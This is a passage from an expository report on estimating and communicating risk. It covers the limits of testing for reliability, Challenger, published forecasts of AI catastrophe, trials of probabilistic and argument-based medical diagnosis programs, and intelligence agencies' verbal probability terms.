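| Cara | 50% | 50% | 90% | 0.20 |

Ann is perfectly calibrated because she gave all ten scripts a 20% chance of damage and two caused damage. But her estimates don't help a manager decide which scripts to stop. Ben is also calibrated, and he scores better because he narrowed the danger to four scripts. Only Cara rated both harmful scripts above all the harmless ones, so a manager who stopped the two she rated highest would have stopped the right ones. Her score is still the worst of the three because she gave a 50% chance of damage to eight scripts that ran safely.

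Calibration and the ability to tell cases apart are different skills, and which one matters depends on the use. A company that reviews the riskiest tenth of its scripts by hand needs Cara's skill at telling scripts apart, while one that compares each figure with a fixed limit needs calibrated numbers. Ten outcomes are far too few to judge anyone on either skill. Studies of whether finer figures improve accuracy in geopolitical forecasting use very large numbers of forecasts.

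### What a clean record can prove

Rare failures are hard to score because the record contains few or none. A clean record still puts an upper bound on the failure rate. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For the agent's 300 scripts, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. An agent that caused a serious loss in 1% of its runs would still produce a record this clean about one time in 20.

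The estimate of 0.33% and the bound of 1% come from the same 300 runs, so an assessor who reports only the estimate leaves out that the probability could be as high as 1%. Both figures assume that the runs were alike and independent. A new version of the underlying model, or a switch from test data to live data, breaks that assumption, and the count of runs should arguably restart from zero.

The bound falls slowly. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. Littlewood and Strigini explained in 1993 why this prevents testing from proving very high reliability. Their main example was the requirement that a civil aircraft suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of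 at least one such failure.

They asked what someone with no prior opinion should conclude after watching a program run for a time t₀ without failing. On their model, the chance that it survives a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. To establish even odds of another billion hours without a failure, testers would have to watch the program run without one for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years.

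Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve this problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early and those that remain rarely cause one. In one control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time to the next failure increased by a factor of 3.6 between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

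Other evidence helps less than one might expect. If a company's development method has produced ten reliable systems out of ten, the formula used above for the agent's scripts still gives a one-in-twelve chance that the next one will be unreliable. Writing several versions of a program and comparing their answers reduces failures, but by much less than it would if the versions failed independently, because they tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A mathematical proof applies to a description of the system, and the description can be wrong.

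Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an assessor who tests a program for a thousand hours can conclude that its typical time to failure is a million hours only if they more or less believed that from the start. That belief has to rest on reasons, such as the simplicity of the design. At very low failure rates, a stated probability therefore depends mostly on arguments and hardly at all on the test record, but a reader who sees only the number cannot tell this.

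Engineers can also design a system so that nobody needs the very low figure. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, assessors could never assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and plants added separate safeguards. A tested backup serves the same purpose in the deletion example. If the script does damage once in 300 runs and the backup fails once in 100, an unrecoverable loss happens about once in 30,000 runs. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the failures are independent, and in Grigorev's accident they were not.

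### Challenger

Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, NASA's management gave a precise figure for the risk of losing a shuttle without such support. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that management put the chance at 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. At management's rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

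Earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets provided a reference class. NASA's range safety officer had looked at nearly 2,900 of them and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Some of those failures came from early design errors that engineers later fixed, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fair failure rate for mature rockets, and that special care might bring it a little under 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no crew. With a crew aboard, they wrote, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0", and they described their own approach as engineering judgement rather than numerical probability. Feynman asked why, in that case, management's figure differed so much from the judgement of its engineers.

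The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. By the 3/n rule, that record excludes only failure rates above about 12%. During those flights, hot gas had also eroded rubber seals in the boosters, which the designers never intended. On one flight, the gas eroded part of a seal a third of the way through. In tests, that part had failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman took the erosion as a sign that the design had already failed, as a crack a third of the way through a bridge beam would be. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, close to the rate the engineers had expected.

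Challenger's engineers had a good numerical estimate of the risk, although people often cite the disaster as a warning against numbers. The argument that there was "a safety factor of three" was as misleading as management's probability of 1 in 100,000. The engineers' doubts disappeared from view because management stated a figure that nobody had derived from the flight record, and didn't give the reasons an outsider would have needed to challenge it.

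### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

There are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a probability, yet many people give one. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, criticised the figure for lending authority to a guess. She also restated it as a forecast for 2030, which shows how easily the date attached to a probability gets lost. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used words instead of a number. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", which is too vague to score for accuracy.

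The Forecasting Research Institute has collected most of the group estimates. Its 2022 tournament included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on earlier questions. It brought together 22 people, some concerned about the danger and others sceptical, for *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. It surveyed a standing panel of experts in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In September 2026 it launched a dashboard of forecasts by AI models, introduced in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

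| Forecaster | Outcome | Horizon | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Over 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Concerned group | AI causes existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical group | AI causes existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12% |
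| Expert panel, 2026 | AI causes the death of a tenth of humanity | 2050 | 2% |
| Four AI models, 2026 | AI causes the death of a tenth of humanity | 2050 | 6% |

Some of the spread comes from the different outcomes and dates. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* reports that 272 experts in a Delphi study put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%, but their definition of catastrophic included a financial loss of $100 billion. The concerned and sceptical groups answered the same question, so definitions can't explain why their estimates differed by a factor of more than 160. There isn't much agreement within each group either. Among the AI experts of 2022, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.25% to 12%.

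The dashboard, the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), uses four leading models. At launch they were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Each week, every model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The headline figure is the median, which was 0.47% for a catastrophe by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For 2050, the four models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

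The institute argues that these forecasts should be taken seriously because in July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting ability. That is good evidence about forecasts on questions like those in the test, whose answers are known soon enough to score.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between people who have thought separately. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models a survey question about extinction or a similar permanent loss of human control. Their median answer was 10%, and 90% of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question, the median was 5% and the equivalent range was 0% to 70%. The models had no web access, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.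 Kauk concludes that the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written. Taking the median of their answers would not cancel an error that all the models learned from the same texts.

### Whether such figures should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these numbers. They say forecasters have no reference class, because we can't learn from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine, and no reliable theory either. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact, though nobody has observed one, because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that relates them to large ones. Without a reference class or a reliable theory, Narayanan and Kapoor write, AI forecasters are offering "feelings dressed up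 as numbers". They add that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, which a guess does not provide.

They also argue that a track record cannot show that a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. Suppose one forecaster always states the true probability, and another does the same except that they say 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, the first would need to make about a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score.

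That number is so large mainly because the two answer different questions, so luck affects each score separately. If both answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough, or about 800 if every question concerned an event with a chance below 1%. A forecaster who gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated disasters, none of which happened, would already look too pessimistic, by the same arithmetic as the agent's 300 clean runs. Researchers could therefore test how well people judge rare events in general. But they have no set of past cases that resemble extinction by AI, and this lack is the main basis of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

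The same ignorance makes a low estimate as hard to defend as a high one. A reader made this point in a comment on the essay, asking whether policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on people who want restrictions, who must justify their estimates. Someone who cares more about preventing a disaster than about avoiding needless restrictions could place that burden on those who oppose restrictions.

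Hickman (2024) answered the essay from inside the forecasting community in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. Defenders of forecasting often argue that people do not have to take forecasters on trust, because probabilities let everyone see who has been right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, because they think a good record of forecasting AI milestones, such as benchmark scores, is evidence about future milestones.

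The 2022 tournament allows a partial test of whether skill on near-term questions carries over to distant ones. Of its 172 questions, 38 had answers by the time the Forecasting Research Institute scored them. The correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so adopting the opinion of the best short-term forecasters wouldn't settle the dispute. Skill may still carry over, since nobody knows yet which long-term estimates are right.

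Superforecasters, the forecasters with the best general records, also did badly on the questions about AI. They had given a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did, while domain experts had given 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that if anyone's extinction estimates deserved weight, it was the superforecasters'. These results count against that preference, although four questions are a small sample, and closer to one test than to four because they all depended on how fast AI would improve.

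Exchanging reasons didn't close the gap either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants had four months and a financial incentive to persuade one another, but neither side moved the other much.

The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. Some of the expert panel's forecasts can be checked sooner, and these concern harm rather than benchmarks. Americans reported losing nearly $21 billion to cybercrime in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to forecast these reported losses, and the median forecast for 2026 was $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid.

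## Tests of both methods in medical decision support

Doctors can check a diagnosis, often within days, because a surgeon operates or the patient gets better, while nobody can yet check most long-range forecasts about AI. Since the 1970s, researchers have used medical cases to test programs that calculate probabilities and programs that weigh arguments. To compare the two methods fairly, a researcher would give both the same observations of the same patients and change only the way of weighing them. Few studies came close to this. Most compared doctors who had a computer with doctors who didn't, which can show whether the computer helped but not which method is better.

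### Bayesian diagnosis of abdominal pain

The surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues built the best-known probability program at Leeds, in England. Hasman describes how it worked in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*. A doctor recorded the patient's history and examination on a form, and the program used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each of seven conditions, including appendicitis and "non-specific" pain, for which doctors find no apparent cause. The rule needs probabilities such as how often people with appendicitis have a given symptom, and de Dombal's team took these from the records of real patients.

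In 1971 the team ran the program alongside the surgeons on 304 patients with sudden abdominal pain, without showing the surgeons its answers. The condition to which the program gave the highest probability was correct in 91.8% of patients. The most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 79.6%, despite often seeing the patient hours later, when the signs were clearer. The program identified 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, and the senior doctors identified 75. The program mistook non-specific pain for appendicitis six times, compared with 27 times for the senior doctors. It could not have diagnosed eight patients who needed urgent surgery for conditions that were not on its list, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst.

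The trial compared a calculation with unaided doctors. A program that added up arguments from the same forms might have done as well, so the result doesn't show that probabilities work better than arguments. In a narrower experiment, the Leeds group replaced the frequencies from patient records with clinicians' own estimates of the same probabilities, and Hasman reports that the program's performance fell significantly.

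The program did less well outside Leeds. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) describes a trial with 16,737 patients in eight hospitals, comparing a period before the program arrived with a period after. The first doctor to see the patient made the right diagnosis in 45.6% of cases before and 65.3% after. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Deaths among all patients fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

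The computer accounted for only part of this improvement. In four of the hospitals, Adams and colleagues gave different parts of the package to different groups of doctors. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7% with the structured form alone, and to 64.8% with the form and the computer. More than half of the gain therefore came from making doctors ask a fixed set of questions and write down the answers. The scoring also increased the measured gain, because it counted a missing diagnosis as wrong, and the first doctor gave no diagnosis in 14% of cases before the trial but only 2% during it.

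The program's first choice was right in 68.2% of the cases that doctors ran through it, well below the 91.8% at Leeds. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, reported worse results from 6,962 cases in three Scottish hospitals. The original program was right in 48% to 59% of them and an amended version in 56% to 62%, while the doctors were right in 65%. In a review, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989), Sutton credited much of the benefit of such systems to structured forms, and some to telling doctors how their diagnoses had turned out. He thought future work should concentrate on the forms and feedback rather than on the computer.

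Hasman's account explains part of the decline. Hospitals receive different mixes of patients, depending on whom local doctors refer, so a disease common at one hospital may be rarer at another. Doctors in different places also understood the terms on the form differently. Either difference makes probabilities from Leeds wrong for the new hospital, and the program's output would not reveal the error because the percentages look just as exact.

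Few hospitals adopted the program for regular use. A prediction took about five minutes, too long for a doctor with 15 to 20 patients a day. Doctors may also not have felt they needed the prediction. Hasman describes a later study of trainee doctors in an emergency department, who were more than 90% confident of their diagnoses but right in less than 60% of cases.

### Certainty factors

MYCIN, a program for diagnosing infections, used a method somewhere between arguments and probabilities. Its knowledge consisted of if-then rules. A rule might link the appearance of bacteria under a microscope to a particular species. Each rule had a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 that showed how much the evidence increased belief in the hypothesis, or decreased it if the number was negative. Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, who created the method, defended it by showing that MYCIN performed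 as well as experts. But good rules might have performed as well with a different method of combining them.

Heckerman (2013), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, a paper written in the 1980s, showed that the numbers could not mean what their definition said. Shortliffe and Buchanan had defined a positive factor as the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes, and a negative factor as the share of the existing belief that it removes. If p is the probability before the evidence and q the probability after it:

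- Positive factor = (q − p) / (1 − p)
- Negative factor = (q − p) / p

In Heckerman's example, a hypothesis starts at a probability of 40%, and two findings have factors of 0.7 and −0.5. If the doctor considers the favourable finding first, the probability rises to 82% and then falls to 41%. If the doctor considers the unfavourable one first, it falls to 20% and then rises to 76%. By this definition, the probability that the patient has the disease depends on the order in which the doctor considers the findings.

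MYCIN itself gave the same answer in either order because it combined the factors by another formula, which here gives (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. But by its designers' definition, a factor of 0.4 would raise the probability from 40% to 64%. That matches neither of the earlier calculations, so the number MYCIN produced was not the quantity its designers had described.

Heckerman repaired the definition by treating the factor as a rescaled likelihood ratio. If the ratio is λ, the factor is (λ − 1) / (λ + 1). A factor of 0.7 corresponds to a ratio of 5.7, and a factor of −0.5 to a ratio of one third. Applying both, in either order, raises the probability of the hypothesis from 40% to 56%. As with any multiplication of likelihood ratios, the pieces of evidence must be independent of each other both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Heckerman showed that this generally cannot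 hold when there are three or more competing diagnoses, as there usually are.

He also criticised how MYCIN's developers obtained the numbers. They asked experts questions such as "Given E how strongly do you believe in H?" An expert could answer with the change in belief that the evidence causes or with the resulting belief, and the two can differ greatly, as they did for the 20-year-old with a suspected ulcer. An assessor who grades a safety argument as "strong" without saying which of the two they mean creates the same ambiguity.

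### Three ways of scoring the same biopsies

Pathfinder was a program for diagnosing lymph node diseases. Heckerman and his colleagues first used a method inspired by Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to probability in which an assessor can leave part of their belief uncommitted. They later switched the program to Bayes' rule without telling the pathologist who had supplied its knowledge and was testing it. After several cases, he asked what they had done to the program and called it fantastic.

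*An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (Heckerman 2013, first published in 1988) reports the formal test that followed. The test is the closest this literature comes to a controlled comparison, because all three methods used the same expert's estimates of how often each feature appears in each of 51 diseases.

- Simple Bayes multiplies those estimates for each disease, assuming that the features are independent once the disease is known.
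- The odds-likelihood method treats each disease as a separate yes-or-no question. It is a close relative of MYCIN's certainty factors.
- The naive Dempster–Shafer method adds up the support for each disease.

A trainee pathologist recorded the features of 26 biopsies. The expert read each list of features, gave his own probabilities for the diseases, and then rated the three sets of results from 0 to 10 without knowing which method had produced which. He also stated how bad each possible misdiagnosis would be, which Heckerman expressed in micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death). Two biopsies were dropped from the study, leaving 24.

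| Method | Agreed with the expert's best diagnosis | Expert's rating | Average loss from misdiagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 17 of 24 | 8.52 | 831 micromorts |
| Odds-likelihood | 17 of 24 | 7.33 | 831 micromorts |
| Naive Dempster–Shafer | 12 of 24 | 0.03 | 10,587 micromorts |

For a patient, moving from simple Bayes to the last method was like accepting an extra 1 in 100 chance of death. Heckerman thought the main reason was that this method could not count evidence against a disease. If a feature ruled a disease out, the disease kept the score it already had. The result shows how badly a method can perform when it adds up supporting reasons without subtracting objections. It does not show that weighing arguments performs badly in general, because Fox's method does count objections.

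The first two methods differ more subtly. Suppose that a feature appears in 80% of patients with disease A, 60% with B and 20% with C, and that the three diseases are equally common. The feature is evidence for A over B. But it is also more common in B than the average of 50% for A and C, so it supports B too under the odds-likelihood method. After many such features, that method gives A and B a probability of one half each, whereas simple Bayes converges on A. An assessor who only recorded a plus sign for each supporting feature would also end with a tie between A and B.

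The expert's preference for simple Bayes over odds-likelihood was not quite significant at the usual 5% level. In five of the 24 cases he preferred odds-likelihood, apparently because simple Bayes had counted overlapping features twice, which made its probabilities too extreme.

The test was also small, and its standard was one expert's opinion, not the patients' actual diseases. All three methods started from numerical probabilities, so the test did not compare numbers with arguments. Heckerman showed that the rule for combining evidence can matter a great deal, but he warned against extending the result to other fields.

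### Trials of programs that weigh arguments

In 1980, Fox, Barber and Bardhan published a comparison of a qualitative, rule-based program with Bayes' rule for diagnosing dyspepsia (indigestion), and found the two roughly comparable in accuracy. This comparison tests the difference between the methods more directly than a trial of a computer against no computer. However, the rules and the table of probabilities may contain different medical knowledge, so similar accuracy does not prove that the method of weighing evidence made no difference.

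In a simulation published in 1991, Chard tested the narrower question of whether a Bayesian calculation needs exact figures. Replacing exact probabilities with coarse grades of probability reduced accuracy only slightly. Both versions used the same Bayesian method, so the simulation did not test how well arguments perform compared with probabilities.

The later trials mostly tested whether an argument-based program helps. In a controlled study, doctors using CAPSULE, a prescribing program that counts pros and cons, agreed with experts' choices 70% more often than without it. They also missed a cheaper and equally effective drug half as often. Fox, who reports these results, helped develop the program. A 70% increase could mean a rise from 20% agreement to 34% or from 50% to 85%. CADMIUM, which gives every argument equal weight, clearly improved radiographers' ability to find and diagnose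 abnormalities in breast X-rays. Researchers also evaluated LISA, which advises on chemotherapy doses for children with leukaemia, by comparing doctors' decisions with and without it. None of these three trials included a version that used probabilities, so they can't show that the arguments caused the improvement. Given the Leeds trials, it is unclear how much of it came from making doctors consider the same list of factors every time.

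Parsons and colleagues report a comparison between RAGs, the program that adds up weights of 1, 2 and 3 for a family history of breast cancer, and Cyrillic, a commercial program that calculates genetic risk as a probability. Across 50 families, the two programs put every woman in the same risk category.

This is the best result for simple weights, but it concerns only three broad categories (normal, moderately raised and high risk). Two programs can put a woman in the same category while giving widely different probabilities that she will develop cancer. By the 3/n rule for clean records, fifty agreements are also compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to 6% in similar families. Agreement with Cyrillic shows that RAGs can replace a probability program for this purpose, but it doesn't show that either program correctly predicts who will develop cancer.

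### Why crude weights often do nearly as well

The psychologist Robyn Dawes gave the classic explanation in 1979. He examined predictions based on a few facts, such as how well graduate students would do given their test scores and earlier grades. Formulas that weighted each fact equally often predicted about as well as formulas with statistically fitted weights, and better than experts' own judgements. People still had to choose the right facts and know whether each one was a good or a bad sign.

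The arithmetic shows why. Take two clues, x and y, measured on the same scale and unrelated to each other. Suppose the best formula is 2x + y and an assessor uses x + y instead. The correlation between the two scores is

(2 + 1) / (√5 × √2) = 0.95

so they put most cases in nearly the same order. If the clues tend to occur together, with a correlation of 0.5, the scores correlate at 0.98. Equal weights do much worse when one clue matters far more than the rest. If x deserved 20 times the weight of y, the correlation for unrelated clues would fall to 0.74.

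The same thing happens in diagnosis. Suppose a patient has abdominal pain and the doctor is considering three equally common diseases. In the invented example below, each number is how many times more common a finding is in that disease than in non-specific pain. The exact score is the product of a disease's three numbers. The sign score adds 1 for each number above one and subtracts 1 for each number below one.

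| Disease | Pain moved to lower right | Tender at lower right | Fever | Exact score | Sign score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 4 | 3 | 2 | 24 | +3 |
| Inflamed gallbladder | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Blocked bowel | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | −3 |

Both methods rank the diseases in the same order. Appendicitis is ahead of gallbladder disease by a factor of 48. Even if all six numbers in those two rows were wrong by a factor of 1.9, each in the direction that favors gallbladder disease, appendicitis would still come first.

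In their 1996 paper *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*, Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013) summarise a much larger test. A belief network is a diagram that links diseases to findings, with probabilities for the links. The group took three networks for liver and bile diseases, added random errors to their probabilities, making 273 versions in all, and ran 291,200 diagnoses. The errors were large even at the lowest level, where a probability of 80% could easily become 29% or 98%. Yet the average probability that the networks gave to the correct diagnosis fell only modestly, except at the highest level of error, where some kinds of error caused a sharp decline.

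One reason is that when a patient has many test results, the diagnosis is usually close to certain, and moderate errors in the inputs do not change it. With all the evidence available, the original networks assigned the correct diagnosis an average probability of 97.8%. With only the patient's first complaints, the average was much lower, falling to 22% for one network.

The measure of performance is another reason for the finding, and it makes the finding less reassuring. Henrion and colleagues imagine a disease present in 70% of patients with certain findings. One program always answers 70%. An erratic one answers 100% half the time and 40% the other half. Both give the true answer an average probability of 0.58, so by this measure the errors appear to do no harm. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the steady program scores 0.21 and the erratic one 0.30. A doctor who operated only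 above 60% would also treat similar patients differently depending on which answer the erratic program gave.

Some errors in probabilities are harmful by any measure. Wrongly estimating a probability as zero rules out a disease whatever the other evidence shows. In the two biopsies that Heckerman had to leave out, two of his methods gave every disease a belief of zero. Simple Bayes does this when, for each disease, the expert had called at least one of the recorded features impossible. Heckerman (2019) reports in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* that the expert reassessed all the probabilities for a later version of Pathfinder, paying close attention to unlikely events.

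### When the unlikely disease is the deadly one

Ranking diseases by likelihood is only part of a doctor's task, because some mistakes are much worse than others. One of Heckerman's examples is mistaking Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymph system, for a viral infection. At the time, prompt treatment gave a patient about a 90% chance of a cure, but the chance fell below 20% if the mistake delayed treatment until major symptoms appeared.

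Suppose a patient has a swollen gland, and two findings point to a virus and one to Hodgkin's disease. Counting signs ranks the virus first, and so do the exact probabilities if they are 98% for the virus and 2% for Hodgkin's. The doctor must still decide whether to do a biopsy now or wait. If a failure to cure means death, waiting adds 0.02 × 0.7 = 1.4%, or 14,000 micromorts, to the patient's risk of death. If the pain, expense and danger of a biopsy are together as bad as 100 micromorts, the doctor should do one now, even though the patient almost certainly has a virus.

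If the chance of Hodgkin's is instead one in 100,000, waiting carries a risk of only 7 micromorts, so the doctor should wait. The plus and minus signs have not changed. The right decision switches at a chance of about one in 7,000, and the doctor cannot tell from the plus and minus signs whether the patient's chance is above or below that. A doctor could add a rule that a possibly fatal disease overrides all other arguments, but applying it strictly would send nearly everyone with a swollen gland for a biopsy.

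How often it matters to weigh consequences as well as probability depends on the evidence. In the Pathfinder study, choosing the diagnosis with the best expected consequences instead of the most likely one reduced the average loss by only 20 micromorts. In 20 of the 24 cases, 95% of the probability fell on diseases with the same treatment and outlook, so weighing the consequences could change little. But the pathologists had a biopsy to examine. A family doctor who has only felt a swollen gland is much less certain and has more reason to consider consequences.

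Numbers also helped the Pathfinder expert judge severity. He first ranked the diseases from least to most undesirable, then had to say how much money he would pay, or what risk of death he would accept, to avoid each one. About halfway through he remarked, "The dollar is forcing me to think very carefully!", and he changed his ranking considerably. He was only one person doing an unusual task, but he had evidently felt that his ranking in words was settled until he tried to put figures on it.

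### From patients to AI systems

These trials depended on circumstances that are common in medicine. Doctors see the same diseases repeatedly, they usually learn the right answer, and they can list most of the possibilities beforehand. At Leeds, fewer than 3% of the patients had a condition outside the main list.

Approving an agent's commands is the AI decision most like these medical ones. A company could record several thousand requests, have one group of reviewers weigh arguments and another estimate probabilities from the same facts, and compare both groups' judgments with what happened. Both groups should fill in the same form, because the Leeds trials suggest that the form alone could produce much of the improvement. Probabilities from one company may not suit another whose engineers give their agents different work, just as those from Leeds did not suit the Scottish hospitals.

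Crude weights are also less safe for a decision near the break-even point than for a diagnosis with a clear leader. In the deletion example, the company would break even at a 0.25% chance of an unrecoverable loss, since $500 is 0.25% of $200,000. The estimate from the agent's record is 0.33%, which is above the break-even point, but half that estimate would be below it. An error of a factor of two is therefore enough to change the decision, whereas appendicitis stayed in first place after much larger errors.

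Releasing a new model is less like medicine. The developer has few comparable releases to count, and most of its probabilities would be experts' estimates. The Leeds program performed worse when it used such estimates instead of frequencies from records. The developer also has no established calculation like Cyrillic to compare with its own grading. The findings about imprecise numbers also don't help with hazards that nobody has listed. Henrion and colleagues generated their test patients from the same body of knowledge they used for diagnosis, so no patient could have a disease missing from it.

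## How readers understand and use risk given in words or in figures

Unlike the doctors in these trials, who mostly acted on their own diagnoses, a manager deciding on an AI agent's request usually relies on somebody else's judgement, given in a sentence or two of a report. The manager can misread the report even if the judgement is sound. US intelligence agencies have struggled with this problem since at least 1951, and many of the experiments on it use their reports or test their staff. Nearly all of these experiments compare a verbal probability, such as "unlikely", with a figure.

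### "A fair chance"

In early 1961 the CIA was preparing to land a force of Cuban exiles in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the US armed services, reviewed the plan for the defense secretary in February and concluded that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success" (memorandum in U.S. State Department, *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961–1963, Volume X, Cuba*). In April the exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs, and Castro's forces defeated them within three days.

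Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the person who wrote "fair chance" later said he had meant odds of three to one against success. Many people would read the phrase more favourably. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* describes a workshop at which participants put a number on it, with answers ranging from 15% to 75% and a median of 60%. They did not have the memorandum in front of them, so the exercise shows how vague the phrase is but not what President Kennedy understood by it.

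The memorandum also contained reasons for doubt. The chiefs wrote that success would depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces. They had judged the exiles' fighting ability from second- and third-hand reports, and parts of the supply plan were complex and critical. A reader could have asked whether anyone expected an uprising. People usually cite the episode as a reason to state risk in figures, and "25%" would certainly have been harder to take as encouragement than the vague phrase. But the White House also had these sound arguments, and they did not stop the invasion.

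### Kent's attempt to fix the words

Ten years earlier, Sherman Kent had met the same problem on the CIA's Board of National Estimates, which approved the agency's main forecasts. He describes it in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In March 1951 the board wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds.

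Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%, although all of them had agreed to the wording. This hidden disagreement shook Kent even more than the misunderstanding with the State Department.

With a colleague, Max Foster, he drew up a chart of terms. Their first version had 11 grades, which they decided were finer than the evidence could justify. The second had five:

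- almost certain (87% to 99%)
- probable (63% to 87%)
- chances about even (40% to 60%)
- probably not (20% to 40%)
- almost certainly not (2% to 12%)

Kent wanted to reserve "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and to forbid phrases such as "serious possibility". An analyst could then warn of a hazard without implying that they knew anything about how likely it was.

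Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", objected that such definitions gave language a bogus precision. They also argued that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully an analyst chose the term. Kent admitted there was truth in this, but wrote, "I am not reconciled; I deplore it." He gave up trying to get the whole intelligence community to accept one vocabulary.

Analysts kept using vague terms for decades. In *It Matters Whether Probabilities are Expressed in Numbers Versus Words*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2016) cite a study of declassified national estimates from 1964 to 1994, in which 96% of the key judgements had no clear numerical equivalent. The Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main product lines in 1976, as Marchio (2014) recounts in *If the Weatherman Can…*. Official lists of terms spread only after the mistaken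 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. According to the National Intelligence University, that estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to require reviews of how analysts express uncertainty. The first version of the directive on analytic standards followed in 2007. A review of the book *War and Chance* on the CIA's website describes a lexicon in the back of a report as now "rote".

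### The official list and its lowest step

Directive 203, the current standard from ODNI, gives analysts two sets of seven terms and strongly encourages them not to mix the two.

| First set | Second set | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1% to 5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5% to 20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20% to 45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45% to 55% |
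| Likely | Probable | 55% to 80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80% to 95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95% to 99% |

The ranges are wide where small differences can matter most. Friedman and colleagues point out that an analyst cannot use these terms to distinguish a chance of one in five from one in 20, or one in 20 from one in 100. A chance of one in a million falls below the lowest range, so an analyst forced to choose a term for it would write "almost no chance" or "remote", the same terms that cover one in 100.

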